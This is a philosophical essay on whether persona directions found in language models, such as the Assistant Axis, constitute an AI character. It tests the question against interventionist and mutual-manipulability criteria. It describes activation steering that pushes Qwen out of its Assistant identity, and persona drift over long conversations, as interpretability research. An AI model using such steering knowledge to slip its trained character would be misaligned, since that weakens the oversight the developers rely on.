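# Does a persona direction constitute an AI character? Interventionist and mutual-manipulability tests

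## What a persona direction is and what it would mean for it to constitute a character

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing, so it can continue text from almost any speaker. They then train it to speak as one in particular, the helpful AI assistant that chatbot users meet. In this report, a character is the speaker that a model presents in its answers, with a stable pattern of traits and self-description. The default Assistant is a character, and so is the pirate or stern lawyer that a user asks for. Researchers have found directions in these models' internal states that track which character the model is playing, and they can change the character by pushing the state along such a persona direction. How much this proves is a question about causes and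 components. Philosophers of science debated the general form of that question, mostly in relation to brains and cells, well before anyone applied it to chatbots.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, that it was a debugger and asked for its name. It replied that its name was Qwen and that it was a language model developed by Tongyi Lab. When they asked the same question while adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With a larger multiple of the vector, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. The prompt and the model's trained weights stayed the same throughout. The claim that the vector acts on whatever makes Qwen the Assistant can mean several things, and the transcript supports some of them much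 better than others.

### The direction and how researchers find it

Qwen 3 32B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 64 layers. At each token position, the network has a vector of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. If an early layer computes information about who is speaking, later layers can use it only through the residual stream.

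A direction is a vector *v* of length one in this space. The projection of an activation *h* onto *v* is the inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, a single number that gives how far *h* extends along *v*. Every activation then splits into two parts:

*h* = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ *v* + *h*⊥

where *h*⊥ is everything at right angles to *v*. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model writes. Since *v* has length one, the projection rises by exactly α, the steering coefficient, and *h*⊥ stays as it was at that layer. Later layers read the altered vector, and from there on anything may change.

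To find a direction for the Assistant, Lu and colleagues compared a model playing many characters with the same model playing the Assistant. They drew up 275 roles with another model's help, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive. For each role they prepared five role prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation that tell the model which character to play. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each of a role's five prompts gave 1,200 answers per role.

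A second model then graded the answers. In some the speaker had taken on the role fully, without mentioning that it was an AI; in some it had taken on a few of the role's attributes but still called itself an AI; in the rest it had not played along, and the researchers discarded those. They kept the other two groups apart, dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, and averaged the residual stream at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of the answers that remained. Each average is a role vector. For the default Assistant they put the same 240 questions under four neutral prompts ("Respond as yourself") and once under none, which gave another 1,200 answers and another average. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

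axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing role vectors)

They computed it at every layer, in three models: Qwen, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers have in common, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves whatever differs between them on average. That includes the speaker, but it would also include any consistent difference in tone, length or layout. Answers were graded as fully in role only if the speaker did not mention being an AI, so the axis may, by construction, partly reflect whether the speaker says it is an AI.

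Lu and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find how many directions it takes to tell the roles apart. This method finds the direction along which the role vectors spread most, then the direction at right angles to it that takes up most of the remaining spread, and so on. To cover 70% of the variance among role vectors, Gemma needed 4 components, Qwen 8 and Llama 19. In all three models, the first component runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and it resembles the Assistant Axis. The cosine between the two exceeds 0.71 at the middle layer, which puts them within about 45 degrees of each other. In a space of thousands of dimensions, that is a strong similarity, but the two directions are not identical. On the first component, the default Assistant sits only 3% of the way in from one end of the range that the roles span.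 On each of the next nine, it lies well inside the range, so a full description of its position needs those components too.

Role space also accounts for a modest part of the network's activity. On 18,777 ordinary chat answers, its components accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suppose that much of the rest reflects the answers' content and sentence structure.

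*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, the piece of internal state that carries information, and its content, which is what the information is about. A persona direction is at best a vehicle, so saying that the direction is the Assistant would be like confusing a name with the thing it names. The remaining question is whether the direction helps produce the answers in which the character appears.

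The extraction can't settle that question because it establishes only a correlation, and correlations of this kind are easy to find. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. A result from Lu and colleagues should encourage the same caution. They ran the finished Gemma model's answers through its base version, the network before it was trained as an assistant, and got nearly the same components, with a cosine of 0.93 for the first. A network may enter a pirate-like state just from reading a pirate's lines, whether or not that state would make it write like a pirate.

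### When a direction counts as a cause

Most of this debate relies on an account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, who published his main statement of it in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the core idea is that if *C* causes *E*, then changing *C* in the right way is a way of changing *E*. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, because a drop in air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm.

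Baumgartner and Gebharter quote Woodward's definition of causation in full in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. Roughly, *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on *X* changes *Y* or its probability distribution while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. *X* can also cause *Y* indirectly, which requires a chain of direct causes from *X* to *Y* and an intervention on *X* that changes *Y* while everything off the chain stays fixed. A projection at a middle layer can affect the answer only indirectly, through the layers above it.

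The argument now depends on the definition of "intervention". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a manipulation *I* of *X* must meet four conditions to be a valid test of whether *X* causes *Y*.

- *I* alone sets the value of *X*. Someone who clamps the barometer needle has cut it loose from the air pressure. Someone who only leans on it has not.
- *I* does not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. A drug trial breaks this condition if the mere act of giving the pill cheers the patients up and so speeds their recovery, while the drug itself does nothing.
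- *I* does not itself come from something that affects *Y* by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure first, and then sets the needle to match, will find that the needle predicts storms again.
- *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were. If patients give up their old medicine on the day they start the new one, nobody can credit the new one with what happens next.

In a steering experiment, *X* is the projection, *Y* is something about the answer, such as who appears to be speaking, and *I* is the line of code that adds α*v*. The third condition gives little trouble, since the researcher can choose α without regard to the conversation. The first is less clearly met, because steering shifts a projection that the prompt has already helped to set, rather than fixing it at a chosen number. A shift is enough to reveal some causal influence if the other conditions hold,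 but those are harder to check. At the layer where it is added, α*v* changes nothing orthogonal to *v*. But a vector that researchers obtained by subtracting averages may represent more than a persona, so adding it may change more than the persona.

Woodward's framework also gives the size of an effect, as a difference between two settings of the cause:

effect = E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*), *B*] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = *x*′), *B*]

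Here "do" marks a value that an intervention sets, E is the average over the model's random choice of words, and *B* is the background, meaning everything else that affects *Y*. The background matters a lot in the case of Alex Carter. Lu and colleagues ran this test on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger, because the unsteered model tends to take on the job while still introducing itself as an AI. The role prompt supplied Carter's profession, and the added vector seems to have weakened whatever kept Qwen from fully adopting the role. The name and the decade of experience came from neither the prompt nor the vector. The experiment measures the effect of the projection given a prompt of that sort.

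### Cause, component or whole basis

If the steering result holds up, someone might use it to argue that the direction causes the character's behaviour, that it is one component of what produces that behaviour, or that it is the whole basis of the character.

The weakest claim is that a persona direction is a cause of the Assistant's behaviour. The data centre's cooling fans are also a cause by Woodward's definition, because switching them off until the chips fail would stop the Assistant from answering, but no one would call them part of the character. Nor would a vector belong to the character just because adding it garbled every sentence and so put an end to the Assistant.

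The component claim is a claim about constitutive relevance, which is what philosophers call the relation between a part and the activity it helps make up. Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate this relation in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch causes the retreat but is outside the mechanism. The mechanism's components are the touch-sensitive neurons, the network that relays their signals, and the muscles that contract. Many other parts of the worm play no role in the retreat, so they are not components.

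Most philosophers in this debate hold that a component does not cause the activity it belongs to. Baumgartner and Gebharter report the two usual reasons. The first is that a cause is separate from its effect, while a part overlaps with its whole. The second is that a cause comes before its effect, while a part's activity happens during the activity of the whole. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. Bert Leuridan disagrees. He argues that anyone who accepts Woodward's theory must treat constitution as causation in both directions, and Baumgartner and Gebharter grant that his case is strong. Few have followed him, partly because his view implies that every mechanism contains instantaneous causal loops between wholes and their parts.

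A component can still cause later stages of the process, as when a neuron fires and a muscle then contracts. That is why people look to causal experiments for evidence about components, and why Carl Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability became the usual starting point. On this criterion, a part counts as a component if changing it changes the whole and changing the whole changes it. For a persona direction, the candidate component is, strictly, the projection taking certain values at certain layers while the model writes, since the direction itself is a line in a space and exists whether or not the network is running.

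The whole-basis claim is far stronger. For it to be true, a character would have to supervene on one projection alone, which means that the character could not differ unless that number differed. Any two answers with the same projection would then come from the same character. Baumgartner and Gebharter use the folding of a *Mimosa* leaf as their example. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The movement supervenes on these three events together, and on none of them alone.

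For the Assistant Axis, this is already hard to believe. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the demon goes along with harmful requests more often. The component counts are also evidence against it, and the researchers think it likely that the Assistant is not really one linear direction and that some of it is in the weights without showing up in the activations. The 4 to 19 components cover only 70% of the differences among the roles that the researchers happened to list, so a defender who appealed to the whole role space instead of one direction would still leave some differences out.

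The word "constitutes" can express either of the stronger claims. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, describes an entire mechanism as constituting the phenomenon it explains. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) write of "constitution or constitutive relevance" as a single relation, which a part can bear to the whole. They also quote Craver's standard that a good constitutive explanation should describe all the relevant components and only those. A direction could be one of those components without being all of them. Except on Leuridan's minority view, "constitutes" does not express the causal claim. Constitutive relevance concerns the component claim, and whether the evidence from steering and removal supports that claim is still worth arguing about.

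### Which activity the direction would be a component of

A component of a mechanism is always a component of some activity. Craver and colleagues insist that the worm has mechanisms only for the things it does, and they compare a mechanism without its activity to a stopped clock, whose working parts people can pick out only because they first think of it running. Williams and colleagues also begin any search for a mechanism by describing the phenomenon, and they add that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, since different divisions serve different purposes. We therefore can't look for "the mechanism of the Assistant" until we specify which activity we mean. The phrase could refer to at least three, and a direction might be a component of one but not another.

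The smallest is showing a trait or an identity in a single answer. It begins with a prompt and a question and ends with a reply. The steering evaluations measure this. Lu and colleagues combined each of their 50 roles with four prompts and five questions like "Who are you?", and a judging model classified each reply as coming from the Assistant, a human, a named nonhuman entity, or a speaker in the mystical style of C-17.

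A model might take on a character briefly without staying in it through a conversation. To study longer exchanges, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The projection stayed in the Assistant's range in conversations about coding or editing text, but fell steadily in those that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The researchers measured the projection in these runs without changing it, so the results alone are correlational. They intervened only in a handful of replayed conversations, by keeping the projection above a floor.

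In the conversation data, the content of the user's latest message predicted well where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but it predicted the change from the previous answer poorly (R² of about 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the message it has just received and much less on its previous position. If so, the projection seems less like a stored state that carries the character from turn to turn and more like a setting that each new message determines, although the user's messages themselves depend on what came earlier.

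The third activity is being the same character across separate conversations, which is what people usually mean when they say a model has a character. Ordinarily, no activations pass from one conversation to the next, but the weights persist, along with any standing instructions. A projection can at most help to produce the Assistant anew in each conversation. Whatever makes it the same Assistant has to include the weights, which keep returning the projection to the same range. Lu and colleagues do not test whether the character stays the same across conversations. They assume it does when they pool 1,200 separate answers into one average and treat the result as the position of one speaker. This sameness is also untested for the characters that steering brings out, since one transcript cannot show whether a second run with the same prompt and vector would bring back Alex Carter or some other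 developer with a different past.

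## The mutual manipulability criterion and the objection to interventions on wholes

Carl Craver set out the criterion in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and he modelled it on the way neuroscientists work. One of his cases is a mouse that has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. To learn whether the hippocampus belongs to the mechanism, researchers can interfere with it and watch where the mouse swims, which is a bottom-up experiment. They can also set the mouse swimming and record from the hippocampus, which is a top-down one. Baumgartner and Gebharter write the criterion out in three clauses, for the behaviour Φ of a part and the behaviour Ψ of a whole:

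- The part and its behaviour lie within the whole and its behaviour, in space and in time.
- Some possible intervention on Φ changes Ψ, or at least the probabilities of its values.
- Some possible intervention on Ψ changes Φ, or at least the probabilities of its values.

In the "do" notation, the last two clauses become:

P(Ψ | do(Φ = φ)) ≠ P(Ψ | do(Φ = φ′)) for some values φ and φ′

P(Φ | do(Ψ = ψ)) ≠ P(Φ | do(Ψ = ψ′)) for some values ψ and ψ′

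The two lines look alike, but most of the debate since 2007 has been about whether do(Ψ = ψ) makes sense when Ψ is a whole and Φ is one of its parts.

### The clauses for a persona direction

Let Ψ be the model's playing of a character over one answer, with the Assistant, a pirate and a mystic among its possible values. Let Φ be the projection onto a persona direction at one middle layer. Φ easily satisfies the parthood clause, because the residual stream at that layer is part of the network and takes its values while the network writes the answer. But the projection onto a random direction in the same space also satisfies it, so this clause excludes almost nothing and the test depends on the other two.

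The obvious way to test the bottom-up clause is to steer the model by changing the projection and see who seems to be speaking. For the top-down clause, it is to give the model a role prompt, such as telling it to be a pirate, and measure the projection. Role prompts are bound to change the projection onto the Assistant Axis to some extent, because Lu and colleagues built the axis from a difference of averages. If *v* is that difference scaled to length one, then the two averages differ in their projection onto *v* by exactly the length of the difference, whatever the axis represents. A real test of the top-down clause would need roles and questions that were not used to find the direction.

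Craver's criterion concerns what parts do, as when neurons fire or muscles contract. A projection's being −3 doesn't sound like something a part does, but Baumgartner and Gebharter's plant example suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle to counting a projection as a component. They include the pressure in a *Mimosa* leaf's cells among the things that make up its folding, and pressure is a magnitude too. The cells are the parts, and losing pressure is what they do. Similarly, the residual stream at a given layer could be the part, and taking on a certain projection could be what it does. The whole doesn't have to be a well-bounded thing either. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, gives the erosion of a riverbank as a mechanism in which no single entity acts, so we can ask what goes into playing the Assistant without first deciding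 whether the Assistant is an entity.

A more awkward difference is that the plant's cells are already distinct from one another, while a direction isn't distinct from nearby directions. For example, the first principal component of role space has a cosine of at least 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, so adding α times a unit vector along the component raises the projection onto the axis by at least 0.71α. If steering along one of them changes the character, steering along the other probably will too, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. At most, it could show that something near the axis is a component of the character.

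### When only one direction of change works

Suppose that steering along a direction turns the Assistant into a mystic, but prompting the model to be a mystic never changes the projection onto that direction. Or suppose the reverse, that prompts change the projection but steering has no effect. Philosophers disagree about what Craver's criterion implies in such cases, and the disagreement starts with how to read two sentences in his book. He wrote that manipulability in both directions is enough to establish relevance, and that its absence in both directions is enough to establish irrelevance.

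Let *B* stand for "changing the part changes the whole", *T* for "changing the whole changes the part", and *R* for "the part is constitutively relevant". Craver and colleagues put the two sentences like this:

(*B* and *T*) → *R*

(not-*B* and not-*T*) → not-*R*

Baumgartner and Gebharter read the two lines together as a definition, on which a part is relevant if and only if both *B* and *T* hold. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini did the same in 2017. Craver and colleagues answer that this reading misplaces a negation. To get a definition, the second line would have to begin with "not (*B* and *T*)", which is true when either fails. As written, the line covers only cases where both fail.

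| Changing the part changes the whole | Changing the whole changes the part | Craver and colleagues | Baumgartner and Gebharter |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | component | component |
| yes | no | undecided | not a component |
| no | yes | undecided | not a component |
| no | no | not a component | not a component |

The middle rows remain undecided because each result has more than one possible explanation. If steering works but role prompts don't change the projection, steering may be forcing the network into a state it never enters when it ordinarily plays a mystic. The prompts may also have described the wrong kind of mystic. If prompts change the projection but steering has no effect, the projection may be a by-product of the character, or it may be a real component, with other parts of the network compensating for any change to it.

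Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, grant that some passages in Craver's book describe the criterion as merely sufficient, but point out that he doesn't use it that way. When people perform a mental task, blood flow in the brain increases, so *T* holds. Craver argues that the blood flow is still not a component, because preventing the increase wouldn't stop anyone from doing the task. He infers this from the failure of *B* alone. Krickel reports the reverse case. A person needs a beating heart to complete a word from its first few letters, so *B* holds, but Craver excludes the heartbeat from the mechanism because changing how people complete words doesn't change the heartbeat. Under the rule in Craver and colleagues' paper, both cases should have been undecided.

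There is therefore a good case for the stronger interpretation as a reading of the 2007 book. Craver's standard for a good explanation rules out irrelevant parts, and nobody can apply that standard with a criterion that never excludes a part that passes half the test. For someone studying a neural network, the weaker version is still safer, because on the stronger version a single backup would be enough to exclude a working part. Even on the stronger version, a negative verdict is harder to reach than it looks. The clauses require only that a suitable intervention be possible, and as Baumgartner and Gebharter note, one failed attempt doesn't show that none is. Researchers can argue for that conclusion only by trying many interventions and failing, or by giving a theoretical argument that rules them all out.

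### Why nobody can intervene on a whole

Baumgartner and Gebharter claim to have a theoretical argument of that kind against the top-down clause, and it applies to every mechanism. They assume that the whole supervenes on its components, that constitution is not a kind of causation, and that Woodward's 2003 definitions of cause and intervention are correct.

Touching a *Mimosa* leaf sets off the loss of potassium ions and the other two events that make up its folding. To test the bottom-up clause, a botanist could block the channels through which the ions leave and see whether the leaf still folds. The obvious test of the top-down clause is to touch the plant and see whether the ions move. The objection is that the touch can't be an intervention on the folding with respect to the ions.

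1. To be an intervention on the folding, the touch has to cause the folding.
2. The folding supervenes on the three events in the cells, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes.
3. Whenever the touch changes the folding, it therefore changes some event in the cells as well. By Woodward's definition, that makes the touch a cause of the event. Suppose that the event is the release of the ions.
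4. The touch is now a cause of the folding and of the release. Causal arrows can connect the three in only three ways.

The arrows could form a chain in which the touch causes the folding and the folding causes the release, but then a whole would cause its own part. If instead the touch causes the release and the release causes the folding, a part would cause its whole. The assumption about constitution rules out both chains. The only remaining option is a fork, in which the touch causes the folding along one path and the release along another. This breaks Woodward's rule against routes that bypass the target, so the touch isn't an intervention on the folding with respect to the ions.

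One could look for a touch that folds the leaf without changing the ions, perhaps by acting directly on the tissue. Such a touch might count as an intervention on the folding with respect to the ions, but it wouldn't satisfy the top-down clause, because the ions don't change. A touch that does change the ions also fails to satisfy the clause, because it isn't such an intervention.

The same argument applies to a role prompt. With fixed weights, the model can't play a different character over an answer unless some activation differs or the random choice of words turns out differently. "You are a pirate" enters the network as a row of tokens and alters the activations layer by layer. It has no separate way to change the character first and alter the activations through that change. If the projection is a component of playing the pirate, it also can't be an ordinary cause of the performance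 that contains it. The remaining option is the fork, in which the prompt is a common cause of the pirate and the projection.

On the strong reading of Craver's criterion, top-down manipulability is necessary for being a component. Since it is impossible, nothing would be a component of anything, which is absurd. On the weak reading, the criterion gives only a sufficient condition for being a component. This avoids the absurdity but leaves the criterion empty, because nothing could ever meet the condition. Kistler, in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, accepts that top-down manipulation is impossible and looks for other empirical criteria.

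Piccinini, in the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, objects that scientists perform these experiments all the time, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. He suspects the definition of an intervention, because the critics use Woodward's and Craver gave his own in 2007. In the comments on the post, Baumgartner replied that Craver's version also forbids a path that bypasses the target, and the argument depends on nothing else in which the two definitions might differ. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Piccinini's first point. People do touch leaves and record ions, or prompt models and record activations. The argument shows only that they haven't intervened on a whole in Woodward's sense, and it leaves open what else they may have learned.

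The argument is less of a problem for steering. Supervenience runs in one direction, so a part can change without any change in the whole, and Baumgartner and Gebharter see no obstacle in principle to intervening on a part. If steering does change the character, the worry about causation between a part and its whole applies again, but only for someone who describes the result as a part causing a change in its whole. Lu and colleagues had a second model judge the text of a reply, which comes after the projection and doesn't contain it, so the projection can cause the text in the ordinary way. A prompt can likewise cause the text that follows it. A researcher who studies only the causes of the text can ignore the dispute, but has not yet shown anything about components.

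### Replies and their costs

In the same comments, Baumgartner listed the assumptions of the argument and asked his critics which one they would give up. One is that the whole supervenes on its constituents without being identical to them. Someone might deny this and say that playing a pirate just is going through a certain sequence of activations. Baumgartner agrees that the problem then disappears, since a prompt can't affect the same thing by two separate paths. But this reply replaces constitution with identity, and it doesn't work for a single direction, because a projection at one layer is not identical to the entire performance.

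Piccinini denies that there are only three possible structures. If I push a shopping cart full of groceries, he writes, that single push also moves the groceries, because they are part of the loaded cart. He calls this a mixed path, with one causal link and one constitutive link. Baumgartner answers that on Woodward's theory the push still simply causes both movements, and he asks for a definition of a mixed path and a way to tell when two such paths are the same. Piccinini's account is more natural, and I suspect most scientists would accept it. It works for the cart because everyone can see what is in it, but the experiment on a persona direction was supposed to find out whether there is a constitutive link, so we can't assume one.

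Leuridan gives up the assumption that constitution isn't causal. This restores the two chains, in which the touch affects the ions through the folding and the folding through the ions, so both of Craver's clauses can hold without changing Woodward's definitions. The result is an instantaneous causal loop, which keeps most philosophers from following him. Krickel explains why this is harder to accept than ordinary feedback. In ordinary feedback, an event brings about a later event of the same type as its own cause, but here an event would help to cause its own cause. For example, a pirate's presence in the answer would produce the projection that was, at that moment, producing the pirate. An experimenter might accept the loop because it lets interventions test the component claim directly, but the claim would then be only that the causation runs both ways.

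*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) changes the definition of an intervention to address the same difficulty in mental causation, where mental states supervene on physical ones. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's reconstruction of the change, an intervention may reach its effect without going through its target, as long as the path goes through something on which the target supervenes. The touch then counts as an intervention on the folding, and the role prompt counts as an intervention on the character. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) defends the change by arguing that the stricter rule would leave higher-level variables with no causal influence.

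Woodward relaxes the definition of causation in the same way, with an unwelcome result. If an amended intervention on the folding changes the ions, then the folding causes the ions to move, and constitution becomes a causal relation. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, accepts that result for an important group of relations between levels. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid it by saying that *X* causes *Y* only if it is possible to change *Y* by changing *X* at a strictly earlier time. A whole and its components change at the same time, so neither counts as a cause of the other.

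Krickel raised another problem in the discussion under Piccinini's post. The exemption covers only paths through things on which the target supervenes. To know that a role prompt is a legitimate intervention on the character with respect to the projection, a researcher would already have to know that the projection is one of the things on which the character supervenes, so the amended definition is circular when used by itself as a test for components.

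Even with the timing rule in place, Baumgartner and Gebharter concede that mutual manipulability is not evidence of constitution. Anything that changes both the whole and the part is then a common cause of the two, which is enough to explain why they change together. Two models of the pirate experiment predict the same data. In both, the prompt changes the character and the projection. In one, the projection is also a component of the character, while in the other the two have no further connection.

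They choose between the two explanations by continuing to look for other causes of the whole. If the whole and its supposed components had no further connection, someone should eventually find a cause that changes the whole without changing any of the components. If every cause found changes at least one component, constitution best explains the failure to separate the whole from its components. The evidence builds up gradually, is never conclusive, and concerns the supposed components as a group. A prompt that changed the character but not the projection onto one direction would therefore not be a counterexample, as long as it changed another supposed component.

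*Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (Romero, 2015) also starts from the common causes. Romero still rejects causation between levels and concludes that experiments across levels are fat-handed rather than ideal interventions, meaning that they influence their ultimate effect along more than one path. In Krickel's reconstruction, a part is a component if every intervention on the whole is also an intervention on some part in the set, and every intervention on this part is also an intervention on the whole.

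Krickel thinks that the last requirement is too strong, because a component can often change a little without any change in the whole. If a small steering coefficient moved the projection but left the Assistant unchanged, the requirement would rule out the projection as a component, even if larger changes turned the Assistant into someone else. Dropping the requirement leads back to Baumgartner and Gebharter's group test, but she objects that this test gives no clear reason to exclude irrelevant parts. For example, one blow from a huge hammer may both stop a moving car and smash its windscreen, though the windscreen has nothing to do with how the car drives. On Romero's reading, every experiment acts on both levels. This also removes the difference between top-down and bottom-up experiments, so prompting and steering would no longer be two independent sources of evidence.

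Krickel's own solution is to divide the whole activity into phases rather than treat it as a single variable. The mouse enters the water, turns left, and later reaches the platform. The turn can cause activity in the hippocampus, and that activity can cause the arrival, because these events don't overlap. On her account, a part's activity is constitutively relevant if it is a spatial part of the whole activity, some phase of the whole causes it, and it causes some other phase. The stomach is also part of the swimming mouse, but in a normal animal its activity meets neither causal condition.

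This suits language models well, because they write one token at a time. A researcher could rewrite the opening sentence of an answer so that the speaker introduces himself as a pirate, then measure the projection fifty tokens later. In another run, the researcher could steer only at that later token and grade only the text that follows. Krickel worries that scientists can't intervene on a swim that has already happened, so they have to compare different swims that are as similar as possible. A model's run can be repeated almost exactly, with the same prompt, weights and random choices, so its runs can be matched much more closely than a mouse's swims.

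A drawback is that all the evidence is now about causes. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, argues that if components are just causal intermediaries between a mechanism's input and its output, there is no special kind of explanation that runs between levels. Krickel still distinguishes components from mere causal intermediaries by requiring them to be parts of the whole, but that requirement excludes almost no directions in a residual stream. A direction that tracked whether the answer was in French could pass, if any change in the later text counted as a change in the character. Krickel also admits that her account may miss cases where part and whole change at the same moment, as when a car's wheels turn and the car moves. Her account also applies to single episodes. If one mouse's stomach growled when it swam fast and the growling threw it off course, the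 growling would be a component for that mouse. A direction that matters in one conversation could be a similar exception, so the experiment has to be repeated over many prompts before it supports a claim about the Assistant in general.

### Fat-handedness that technique can and cannot remove

Craver and colleagues complain in a footnote that the term "fat-handed" is used for two different situations. In ordinary experiments, an intervention is fat-handed because it changes two things, either of which could have produced the effect by itself. A better technique might change only one of them, as a pianist with thinner fingers can avoid hitting two keys at once. But no technique could change a whole without changing any of its parts, because changing the whole consists in changing some of its parts, just as playing a chord consists in playing its notes.

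A role prompt can be fat-handed in both ways. Later layers can use the word "pirate" directly from the prompt, so an answer may mention ships because of the topic, regardless of which character is speaking. The researcher can avoid this by describing the character without using the word, or by asking about tax returns and checking whether the answer still sounds like a pirate. Many side effects of steering are also avoidable, since a cleaner vector might not have them. But if playing the pirate partly consists in certain activations, no rewording will make the model play the pirate without changing at least some of them.

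A researcher can't tell from one experiment which situation they are in. If the projection is only a by-product of the usual pirate prompts, some unusual prompt should produce a pirate while the projection stays at its Assistant value. Finding such a prompt would refute the claim that the projection is the character's whole basis, because the character would have changed while the projection did not. The component claim could survive, since a different set of activations might produce the same pirate. If many different prompts failed to change the character without changing the projection, that would be some evidence for a constitutive link, though its strength would depend on how varied the prompts were and how hard researchers had looked for an exception.

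## Two repaired criteria: matched experiments and no de-coupling

Critics of Craver's 2007 criterion argued that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts. Craver and colleagues responded in 2021 by reinterpreting the experiments so that nobody has to intervene on a whole. Baumgartner and Casini had already responded, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, by treating the impossibility as the mark of constitution. Someone studying a persona direction needs different experiments depending on which theory they choose.

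### From an activity to a process

An experimenter who studies how a roundworm backs away taps its head and then watches for backward movement. Craver and colleagues therefore treat an activity ψ as a process that runs from starting conditions, ψin, to end conditions, ψout. Both lie outside the process, so the tap can be an ordinary cause of everything that happens later, including the firing of a neuron. A causal chain replaces the impossible intervention on a whole:

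intervention → ψin → … → the part's activity φ → … → ψout

The question is now whether φ lies on the way from ψin to ψout. Craver and colleagues give four conditions that together suffice to show that it does, and call the set matched interlevel experiments. Their example of a part is ALML, one of the worm's touch neurons.

- Inhibition: the experimenter sets up ψin while preventing φ, and ψout changes or fails to occur. With ALML silenced, a tap on the head should no longer make the worm reverse as usual.
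- Stimulation: the experimenter produces φ directly, and ψout occurs. A current delivered to ALML should make the worm back up.
- Activation: the experimenter sets up ψin, observes ψout, and detects φ as well. ALML should fire when a tap makes the worm reverse.
- Matching: the φ that the experimenter prevents or produces is the same kind of activity as the φ detected in the activation experiment, and its values overlap with those.

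People often call activation experiments merely correlational. Craver and colleagues consider this only half true, because the experimenter brings about ψin and so learns that the tap makes the neuron fire. Inhibition and stimulation experiments address the separate question of whether the firing helps produce the retreat.

The conditions can be applied to the activity of playing a mystic in a single answer. Here ψin is a role prompt that describes a mystic, followed by a question, and ψout is a reply that a judging model classifies as a mystic's. The candidate φ is a low projection onto the Assistant Axis at a middle layer. To test inhibition, the researcher gives the mystic prompt but holds the projection at its usual Assistant value, and the reply should become less mystical. To test stimulation, they keep the prompt neutral and steer the projection lower, and the model should reply as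 a mystic. To test activation, they give the mystic prompt, keep the runs in which the model plays a mystic, and check that the projection was low.

Unlike a neuron, which can stop firing, a projection always has some value, so the researcher has to decide what counts as preventing a low one. Setting the projection to zero would prevent nothing if it is normally near zero for mystics.

### Why the values have to match

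Without the matching condition, the other three could all hold for unrelated reasons. Suppose a tap makes a worm's neuron fire in an oscillating pattern of bursts. An experimenter then drives the same neuron with a continuous train of spikes at 80 hertz, and the worm turns. Both the tap and the experimenter "activate the neuron", but the tap never produced a continuous train, so nobody has shown that the bursts would make the worm turn.

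The mismatch can also be in amount. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and driving ALML much harder can poison and kill it. Brushing therefore affects the firing rate, and the firing rate affects whether the neuron dies, but brushing can't kill the neuron because the firing rates it produces are too low.

For a projection, the quantitative half of the condition is simple arithmetic. Steering raises the projection by exactly α, so a matched stimulation experiment needs

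α ≈ *p*(mystic prompt) − *p*(neutral prompt)

where *p* is the projection that the researcher measures without steering. With made-up numbers, if neutral prompts give a projection of 20 and mystic prompts give values between −5 and 5, then coefficients from −15 to −25 match. A coefficient of −60 takes the projection to −40, where no mystic prompt puts it. A mystic who appears only at that strength is in the position of the dead neuron, as an effect of the projection that the ordinary process doesn't use.

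Matching the kind of activity is harder. Steering with a fixed coefficient adds the same amount at every token, while the projection under a role prompt may rise and fall within a sentence. Constant steering could then resemble the continuous spike train, even if its average is right. A researcher could instead vary the coefficient so that the steered projection fluctuates as the measured one did.

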